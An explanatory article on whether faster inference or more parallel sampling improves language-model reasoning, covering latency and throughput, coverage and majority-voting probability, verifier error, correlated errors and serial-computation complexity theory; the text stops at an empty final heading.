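# Whether faster inference or more parallel output makes a language model reason better

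## What is meant by speed, volume and better reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it is the core of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Inference is the running of a finished model, and training is the earlier stage in which the model acquires its abilities. The company that runs a model can make inference faster, so that an answer that took a minute takes ten seconds. A user can also ask for more output, such as a hundred answers to one question or one much longer answer. Either change may make the model reason better, or may only deliver the same reasoning sooner or in greater quantity. Which is true depends partly on how models behave and partly on what "better" means.

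### One token after another

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word according to NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking*. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes writing as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model can process a user's question in one pass because all its tokens already exist, but it has to write the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Answers therefore appear on the screen bit by bit, and extra hardware does not automatically make them finish sooner.

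Chance enters at the step where the next token is picked, which is called sampling. Suppose that at some point in a calculation a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the word "subtract" and 0.3 to the word "add". In ten runs, about six will continue with "subtract" and three with "add". Every later token depends on the text before it, so this early difference can lead to a different final answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason why ChatGPT answers the same question differently at different times. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Even at zero, identical inputs may still produce different outputs, according to the documentation of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.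 This variation is useful to anyone who wants several attempts at a problem, because generating the same answer again would add nothing.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, using the same loop. At each step the model takes in everything written so far, so an intermediate result at token 300 is still available at token 3,000. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains, and NVIDIA estimates that these models typically produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens for a question of about 100 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds and a chain of 10,000 takes 200 seconds.

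### Speed for one request and throughput for many

Gaikwad (2026) writes in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an individual work-in-progress draft, that no standard terms exist and that different tools use "latency", "throughput" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. Three quantities matter here. Output speed is the number of tokens per second a model produces for one request. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the finished answer, which is the wait for the first token plus the time to generate the rest. Throughput is the number of tokens per second a whole system produces across all the requests it is handling.

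A model with a higher output speed can still have a higher latency if it writes more tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens at 200 per second takes 50 seconds, while one that writes 1,000 tokens at 50 per second takes 20. Published speeds may not be comparable even when they come from the same organisation. Artificial Analysis' *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* measures output speed from when the first token arrives, while the organisation's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers commercial services, measures it from when the request is sent. If the first token arrives after 2 seconds and the model takes another 10 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, the speed is 100 tokens per second by the first method and 83 by the second.

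The difference between throughput and the other two quantities matters more. A machine that runs one copy of a model, handles one request at a time and writes 50 tokens per second takes 30 seconds to write a 1,500-token answer. With a second, identical machine, two users can get their answers at once and throughput doubles to 100 tokens per second, but each user still waits 30 seconds. Modular, which publishes a handbook on running models, explains that the wait stays the same because a single copy of the model still processes each request from beginning to end. *Scaling Across Hardware* calculates that eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most models) raise throughput from 50 to 400 tokens per second without changing the latency of a single request.

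Operators can also raise throughput without buying anything, by batching, which means running several requests through one machine together. At every step the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training has fixed) from memory, and one reading can serve the whole batch. Each step then yields one new token for every request. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives the relation as a formula:

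throughput = batch size ÷ time between one token and the next

A larger batch raises total throughput but makes each step slower, so each user receives tokens more slowly. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates this tradeoff for Llama 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on eight of Google's TPU chips under ideal conditions. A single request gets about 200 tokens per second. With 16 requests in the batch, total throughput rises to 788 tokens per second, but each request gets only 49. A batch of 240 would need far more memory than those chips have, and would raise the total only to 964, or about 4 per request. *SLIM* (2026) measured the same pattern on four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Throughput levels off well before the memory is full, while latency keeps growing roughly linearly.

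More chips can speed up a single answer if the operator splits one copy of the model across them. Each chip then reads only its share of the parameters, so each token comes sooner. But the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses these two effects to derive the number of chips that minimizes latency. Adding chips beyond that number makes each token slower, even if cost is no concern.

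### One question, eight answers

Suppose a model is asked in eight separate runs, which share only the question, how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but adding these counts the 66 multiples of both twice, so the correct answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. In four runs the model doesn't subtract the overlap and answers 533. In three it answers 467, and in one it makes an arithmetic error and answers 466.

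This is parallel sampling. Based on only eight runs, the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@1, is about three in eight for this question. Coverage, or pass@k, is a looser measure that counts a question as covered if at least one of *k* attempts is right, as it is here. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets out how coverage follows from the chance that a single attempt succeeds when attempts are independent.

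The user wants a single answer, though, so one of the eight must be selected. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes parallel scaling as two operations, producing a set of candidates and selecting one. A majority vote, which submits the most frequent answer, would wrongly submit 533 here. Best-of-N submits the candidate that a scoring model or some other verifier rates highest. How well this works depends on whether the ratings reflect correctness or just a confident style. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate. For this question, it could be a few lines of code that test every number from 1 to 1,000, which would accept only 467. But that program would solve the question by itself, making the model unnecessary. Verifiers are useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a formal proof that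 a proof checker can check line by line.

Conversion measures how well selection works. It is the share of questions with a right answer in the pool for which the system submits a right answer. If a model covers 80 questions out of 100 and the system submits a right answer for 60 of those 80, conversion is 75%, and the user gets right answers to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the questions. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" for much the same thing. A model with high coverage can still give users few right answers if conversion is low.

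Sequential scaling uses the extra computation to extend one line of reasoning. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a process in which each new state of the solution builds on the one before. For example, the model might write 533, reread its working, subtract the 66 numbers it counted twice and reach 467. A longer chain of thought is also sequential scaling. Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which affects how researchers score the results. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) counts a series of revisions toward coverage if any one of them is right, but treats the last as the submitted answer. If a model reaches 467 in its third revision and replaces it with a wrong answer in its fifth and last, the question counts as covered but the submitted answer is wrong.

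The table below gives the waiting times for eight answers of 1,500 tokens each, if each machine handles one request at a time. The times exclude the wait for the first token.

| Equipment | Throughput (tokens per second) | One answer | Eight independent answers | Eight answers, each revising the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 50 | 30 s | 240 s | 240 s |
| Two machines | 100 | 30 s | 120 s | 240 s |
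| Eight machines | 400 | 30 s | 30 s | 240 s |
| One machine, twice as fast | 100 | 15 s | 120 s | 120 s |

Two ordinary machines and one fast machine have the same throughput, so they take the same time to finish eight independent answers. For work that must happen in order, the fast machine takes half as long. If the model and its settings stay the same, the equipment changes only the waiting time, and the chance that any given answer is right is the same in every row.

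### Three meanings of better reasoning

"Better reasoning" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others. (They correspond only loosely to the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence, or intellect far above the human level, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes.)

**(a) The submitted answer is right more often.** This is what a user notices. In the example, replacing the majority vote with the counting program changes the submitted answer from wrong to right, although the eight texts in the pool are the same. Volume can therefore improve results in this sense if the selection step works. Speed can help when there is a deadline, such as one minute, because a faster service can generate more samples or a longer chain of thought in that time. Without a deadline, the same model writing the same number of tokens is as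 likely to be right at 50 tokens per second as at 500.

**(b) The system solves problems that no number of earlier attempts solved within a given compute budget.** The definition needs a budget because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will solve every problem if it has unlimited samples. When they gave the eight models of the small Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, none of the models solved any. A method that solved some of those problems within the same budget would be better in this second sense.

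Generating more output for the same price, or the same output for less, makes more problems affordable to solve, though perhaps not many more. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation, so progress levels off under practical budgets. Sequential scaling may avoid this, because a later step can use a partial result that an independent attempt would have to find again from scratch. Faster inference would help here too, by fitting more steps into the time available.

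**(c) A single attempt is itself better.** The measure here is pass@1, with no pool of answers to select from. Parallel sampling cannot raise it, because every sample comes from the same probabilities. A model that is right three times in eight remains so after a million samples, unless someone uses those samples to train it further, which is no longer test-time scaling. Speed alone cannot raise pass@1 either, though some methods of gaining speed can lower it. Quantization, for instance, stores the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and faster, but Gschwind notes in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (2025) that it can reduce accuracy. A fast service and a slow one may therefore differ in quality for reasons other than how quickly they generate text.

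A longer chain of thought is harder to classify. If the whole chain counts as one attempt, extra length could make that attempt better, and a faster service shortens the wait for the extra tokens. But an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes more compute than one of 1,000, so comparing two pass@1 scores means little without the number of tokens used for each. Experiments are needed to show how much the extra length helps and at what point it stops helping.

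## The probability theory of many attempts

Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Independence is a fair assumption for parallel sampling, where the runs share only the question. If each attempt has probability *p* = 0.01 of being right, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one right answer, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 give 99.996%. When *p* is small, you need about 0.7/*p* attempts for a 50% chance and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. For *p* = 0.01, the exact numbers are 69 and 299.

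Speed enters this formula only through *k*. If a service finishes ten attempts at this problem before a deadline, one ten times as fast finishes 100, which raises coverage from 9.6% to 63%.

### From one problem to a hundred

The problems in a benchmark differ in difficulty, so its expected coverage is the average of the formula over the problems' values of *p*. For example, a benchmark might have 100 problems, of which 40 have *p* = 0.5, 30 have *p* = 0.01 and 30 have *p* = 0. The table gives the expected number of problems with at least one right answer.

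| Attempts per problem | 40 problems with p = 0.5 | 30 problems with p = 0.01 | 30 problems with p = 0 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 42.8 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 70.0 |

The gains from the first ten attempts come mostly from problems that the model already solved half the time. Almost all the later gains come from the 30 hard problems, and none remain after 1,000 attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, in general, coverage rises toward the share of problems for which *p* is above zero.

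Putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates coverage. The average here is 0.203, and 100 problems that all had *p* = 0.203 would reach a coverage of about 90% after ten attempts, while the mixed set reaches only 43%. Bay and Yearick show that the error always goes in this direction. Extra attempts at easy problems are wasted once those problems are solved, so they cannot make up for the slow progress on hard ones.

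### Why average coverage can follow a power law

For any single problem, the chance of having no right answer falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*. But when Brown and colleagues plotted average coverage for whole benchmarks, it rose much more slowly, over thousands of attempts. The curves were close to a power law, in which the share of problems still unsolved shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of the number of attempts, rather than with each added attempt.

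Exponential curves can average out to a power law. For example, if the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range, which is 1/(*k* + 1). That leaves 10% unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially. But after *k* attempts, problems with *p* well above 1/*k* are almost all solved and those with *p* well below it are almost all unsolved, so the average depends on how many problems have *p* below roughly 1/*k*, which moves toward zero as *k* grows.

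Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They measure the shortfall as the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once coverage is high. Under mild conditions, this shortfall falls as *k*^(−*b*) for large *k* if and only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). An exponent *b* below 1 means that problems are concentrated near *p* = 0. They tested this on 128 competition mathematics problems that Brown and colleagues had given to the Pythia models. The distribution of success rates did have this power-law shape near zero, and in most of the cases they examined, even the easiest problems had a *p* of only about 0.01 or 0.1.

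Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reaches the same form from a more specific assumption, that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. His model also has a factor *A* for the highest coverage that the system can reach:

coverage ≈ A × (1 − c·k^(−β))

Here *c* is a constant and β describes how densely the hard problems cluster. Fitting this formula to Brown and colleagues' curves for coding and mathematics gave a β of about 0.35. At that value, ten times as many attempts reduce the shortfall to 45% of its previous size, and halving it takes about seven times as many attempts. If the first halving takes 100 attempts, the second takes about 700 in total and the third about 5,000.

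Many benchmarks may have this shape because of how people build them. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers spread the difficulty and leave out problems that are too easy or too hard, and that researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern. A power law therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems, and another set can behave differently. None of the 100 problems in the table has *p* strictly between 0 and 0.01, so their coverage approaches 70 exponentially and never exceeds it.

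### What a majority vote converges to

Voting needs no verifier, and the classic argument for it is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the theorem for questions with two possible answers. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each is right less than half the time, that chance falls toward zero. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101.

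Most reasoning problems have more than two possible answers. By the law of large numbers, as the number of samples grows, the share that give each answer approaches the model's probability for that answer, so the most probable one wins the vote. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this for language models, where the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the chains of thought that end in it, so two different derivations of 467 both count as votes for 467.

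How quickly the vote settles depends on the margin γ between the most probable answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for *K* votes on a question with *m* possible answers:

chance that the vote returns the most probable answer ≥ 1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2)

If the model's true probabilities on the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5 match the eight runs, they are 0.5 for the wrong answer 533, 0.375 for the right answer 467 and 0.125 for 466. The margin is then 0.125, and the bound, which is cautious, guarantees that 473 votes are enough to return 533 at least 95% of the time. A rougher rule in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), 4 divided by the square of the margin, gives 256 votes. More votes make voting more likely to return the wrong answer, even though a pool of eight samples contains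 the right one 98% of the time.

Voting thus removes random error, which scatters over many different answers, but leaves systematic error, where one particular mistake is more likely than the right answer. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, an answer that appears in only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% are all different. Bay and Yearick found many such wins in a public log of a small Llama model with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Voting levelled off at 45% correct, but the right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

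In the set of 100 problems, voting with enough attempts would solve the 40 with *p* = 0.5, as long as their wrong answers are not all identical. It would fail on any of the 30 with *p* = 0.01 where a single wrong answer has a probability above 1%, which is likely for most questions. If it failed on all 30, voting would give 40 right answers at a coverage of 70, a conversion of 57%. That is about twice what a single attempt achieves, so more attempts improve the submitted answers overall. On the 30 hard problems, however, voting would do worse than a single attempt, which would occasionally be right.

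The accuracy limit of voting depends on how answers are sampled as well as on the model, because sampling affects the probability of each answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) finds that temperature affects both this limit and how quickly voting reaches it. Changing the temperature or prompt can therefore help when more votes can't, if it makes the right answer the most likely one.

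### The ceiling from a verifier that accepts wrong answers

A verifier avoids this problem because it only has to recognise a right answer, even one that occurs once in a thousand samples. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker, the user gets a right answer to every problem the model covers. Mistaken rejections then only increase the number of samples needed.

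Most verifiers do accept some wrong answers. Suppose *p* = 0.01 and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 198 also pass. The pool of accepted answers then holds 298 candidates, of which 34% are right. With *f* for the share of wrong answers that pass, the general formula is

chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

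The probability that a passing answer is right does not depend on the number of attempts. A user who draws samples until one passes will need about 34 attempts on average. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but a passing answer is right only 34% of the time. Raising this to 95% with *p* still at 0.01 would require a verifier that passes no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. If the original verifier also rejected half of the right answers, the figure would fall from 34% to 20%, so when wrong answers can pass, mistaken rejections lower accuracy as well as wasting samples.

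The same verifier is much more reliable on an easy problem. With *p* = 0.5 and the same 2%, an accepted answer is right 98% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by resampling, even with unlimited compute, if the strong model's single attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. In the paper's programming experiments, weaker models produced more solutions that passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set.

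They also observed that the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises with the number of attempts. The set of 100 problems shows why this happens even though each attempt is no different from the one before. In the next table, the system draws up to *k* samples per problem, submits the first that passes, and submits nothing if none does. The verifier again accepts all right answers and 2% of wrong ones.

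| Attempts allowed per problem | Coverage | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 1.6 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 6.4 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 70.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 | −1.4 |

The easy problems get an answer that passes within a few attempts, and it is almost always right. Later attempts go to the hard and impossible problems, where most answers that pass are wrong. The share of submitted answers that are right falls from 93% with one attempt to 49% with 1,000. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to stop after five attempts, even if computing is free. Stroebl and colleagues found that the optimal number of attempts was similarly low in their own data, often under ten.

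The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that *f* is the same for every problem. A set of tests may have no gap for one problem and a large gap for another. The ceiling then varies by problem, but for each problem it still doesn't depend on the number of samples.

### Errors that attempts share

Everything so far assumes that attempts are independent. The usual measure of how far they are not is the correlation ρ, which is 0 if one attempt's failure carries no information about another's and 1 if they always fail together. For *n* votes with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent votes. In terms of precision they are worth only

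effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for surveys, where several people from one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers would. The result can never exceed 1/ρ. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. A million attempts with the same correlation would be worth 3.3.

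Repeated samples from one model can be correlated across a set of problems even when they are independent on each problem. In the set of 100 problems, where attempts are independent by design, the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem is 0.36, because a success makes it more likely that the problem is an easy one. This kind of correlation comes entirely from the spread of difficulty, which the averaged coverage formula already accounts for.

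Bay and Yearick separated it from true dependence between runs. In Brown and colleagues' logs of 10,000 samples per problem, the spread of difficulty alone produced correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. For estimating a model's average score on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at one problem are then worth about two independent observations, so a researcher should add problems instead of attempts. To measure dependence between runs, they compared five separate sessions of the small Llama model on the same problems and found a correlation of about 0.0007. That is close to none, though it comes from one small model at one temperature. (Nitarach reports negative correlations for several larger models, but the estimator he uses gives −1/(*N* − 1) for *N* attempts whenever some succeed and some fail, so his figures are no evidence either way.)

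Coverage may grow slowly because problems vary in difficulty or because attempts become less independent as their number grows. Levi shows that the second explanation also fits the coverage curves without any spread of difficulty, so the curves alone cannot rule it out. If runs on the same problem are nearly independent, as the low figure suggests, the spread of difficulty is the better explanation.

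Attempts become dependent if they share part of their text. Suppose the first half of a solution is correct with probability 0.5, the second half is then correct with probability 0.5, and a solution with a wrong first half always fails. Each complete attempt has *p* = 0.25, and at least one of eight separate attempts succeeds 90% of the time. If the system instead writes one first half and continues it eight times, the chance of at least one success is just under 50%, and more continuations cannot raise it above 50%.

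Combining answers from different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. The second finding suggests that more accurate models may improve a panel less than their individual accuracy suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from one dataset. With independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while Kohli's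 simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple choice inflates this agreement because there are few wrong options to pick from, but errors are also correlated in forecasts of real events, which don't have that limit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models on 568 questions. By Kish's formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

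Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single member. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. These measurements all concern short judgments or forecasts, and long mathematical derivations may offer more ways for attempts to fail independently.

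Correlation also limits how much repeated checking can make up for a weak verifier. In the example with *p* = 0.01, a second check that also passes 2% of wrong answers, independently of the first, would reduce the share of wrong answers that get through to 0.04%, and an answer that passed both checks would be right 96% of the time instead of 34%. Asking the same model to check again helps far less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between the ratings, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model, unlimited ratings would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

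### Whether p is ever zero

The formulas require a value for *p*, but probability theory alone doesn't determine that value for a particular model and problem. *p* is almost never exactly zero, because a model gives every possible text some probability. It can be zero when the software around the model restricts the output, for example by discarding improbable tokens before sampling or by limiting answers to a length too short for any solution.

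That guarantee has little practical value. If a solution needs one particular string of ten digits and the model can only guess each digit, *p* is one in ten billion, and an even chance of success takes about seven billion attempts. A model can also have a positive *p* without reasoning. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, uniform guessing has *p* = 0.001, and 1,000 guesses per problem would include the correct answer to about 63% of a benchmark's problems.

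Observation cannot settle the matter either. A model that fails 10,000 times in a row probably has a *p* below about 0.0003, but it could be 0.0001, a trillionth or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates they can measure and use it to estimate how the rest are spread between 0 and 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. The estimate is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape in that range, where nobody has data. Their power law has no ceiling below 100%, while Levi's formula allows for one through the factor *A*, and the results of a finite number of attempts may fit both.

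This uncertainty can make a temporary plateau in coverage look permanent. If the 30 hard problems in the first table had *p* = 0.0001 instead of *p* = 0.01, coverage would be 40.0 after ten attempts and 40.3 after 100. An experimenter who stopped there would reasonably report a ceiling of 40, but coverage would reach 59 after 10,000 attempts and 70 after 100,000. It could rise again with far more attempts if the 30 problems listed with *p* = 0 actually had a *p* of one in a billion, which would look the same as zero in any of these runs.

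## The theory of steps that must come one after another

The coverage formula takes *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, as given. It can't explain why *p* might be tiny for a short attempt and close to 1 for a long one. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory and processors they need, offers a possible explanation. In some problems each step depends on the result of the one before, so working on many steps at once saves little or no time.

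### A pattern that has to be worked out row by row

Rule 110 turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. Each new cell depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. It is 0 if those three are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. A single 1 surrounded by zeros produces the rows 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. With one processor per cell, a machine can fill in a whole row at once, but it can't start row 1,000 until it has finished row 999.

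*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Rule 110 as an example because it is Turing-complete, so it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. A general shortcut through its rows would also be a shortcut through every other step-by-step computation.

Other problems look serial but can be done in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers with a running total takes 999 additions, one after another. But 500 helpers can each add one pair at the same time, then 250 of them can add the results in pairs, and after ten rounds only the total is left.

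Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that length. The number of processors may grow as a power of the length itself. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so an algorithm whose time grows as the logarithm squared needs on the order of 400 steps.

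Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most theorists believe that P is larger, but nobody has proved it. The problems most likely to be in P but not in NC are the P-complete problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. They include predicting Rule 110 and the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given network of logic gates.

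### What a network of fixed depth can compute

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial if it is not, and they assume that NC is smaller than P. They hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning are inherently serial, and that progress on them therefore requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

The argument applies to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the input tokens at once. One pass through the layers produces one new token. A model with 96 layers therefore performs 96 steps in sequence before its first token, whether the question has 100 tokens or 100,000. Earlier proofs place such a pass in TC⁰, a small class within NC whose circuits keep the same depth however long the input is. A model with more layers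 can handle somewhat longer problems, but its depth is still fixed.

A chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model processes 32,768 existing tokens in 96 sequential steps, but needs 3,145,728 sequential steps to write that many new tokens.

Repetition doesn't always add depth. Diffusion models start from noise and refine a whole output over many passes, which looks serial. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network can't solve anything outside TC⁰, however many passes it makes. The proof assumes that the model has learned its refining task well and that the space of possible solutions doesn't become more complex as the problem grows.

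The evidence that real tasks are inherently serial varies in strength. A proof supports the claim for Rule 110, but the case for mathematical questions rests on a resemblance to the circuit value problem, because a school problem can also be drawn as a graph of calculations that feed into each other. But a problem with six calculations in a row needs only six steps, which may fit within the layers of a large model. The resemblance matters for problems whose chains of dependent steps keep getting longer.

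### How much power each length of chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how a transformer's abilities grow with the length of its chain of thought. In one construction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Each token of the chain records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To recover the symbol at a given tape position, the transformer finds the last token that recorded a change there. A chain of *t* tokens can therefore reproduce *t* steps of any Turing machine.

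They also prove an upper limit on what the transformer can compute. For an input of length *n*, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly *n*² + *t*² steps.

- If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it adds little. The transformer stays within L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which such a chain would help.
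- If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols in order and switches between a fixed set of states.
- If the chain may grow as any power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

The construction assumes that the model's numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. It also requires small changes to the standard design and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. The limits hold without those changes. The claim that the proportional chain adds real power depends on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a similar result by Li and colleagues for models with fixed precision, in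 which a chain of thought makes up for missing layers.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't show that training will find them.

### One long chain against many short ones

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) ask whether many short chains of thought can replace one long one. Their task uses a graph (a set of points joined by links) made of two separate pieces. The model receives the links in random order, along with a starting point and two targets. It must say which target is connected to the starting point, and guessing would be right half the time.

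One of their theorems assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. A transformer with fixed depth and limited precision can then solve the task with a single chain whose length is polynomial in the number of points. A majority vote over constant-length chains does no better than guessing on large graphs, even with polynomially many chains. The vote fails because a constant-length chain is a constant-depth circuit. Running many chains in parallel makes the circuit wider, and the vote adds only a little depth, so the whole system is still in TC⁰.

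Real chains of thought do not have constant length, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also study a simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point in a graph. If the graph is two separate paths of length *L* and the start and targets are endpoints, *L* − 1 lookups are always enough to find the answer. With (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, accuracy is exactly 50%, and taking a vote among such chains does no better than guessing.

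Their strongest result uses a graph with *d* stages in a row. Each stage offers two routes to the next, one of length *l* and one of length 2*l*, and nothing at the fork shows which is shorter. A chain that may look up only points it has already reached needs at least 1.5*l* lookups per stage on average. With a smaller budget, it can finish only by guessing right at unusually many forks, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of stages.

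For example, take 500 stages, each with routes of 10 and 20 links, so that the shortest path has 5,000 links. By their formulas, some strategy with 12,000 lookups succeeds at least 99.995% of the time. With 6,000 lookups, which is still more than the shortest path requires, no strategy is right more than about 50.00003% of the time. A majority vote would need about 500 billion of these 6,000-lookup chains to reach just 67% accuracy. A verifier that recognises a complete path would reduce the number, but a 50% chance of finding one would still take at least a million chains.

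Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that a transformer must search a graph in the way this model describes. But the small transformers they trained on shortest paths behaved much as the model predicts, with success rates close to the probability of guessing every turn correctly.

### What faster hardware changes

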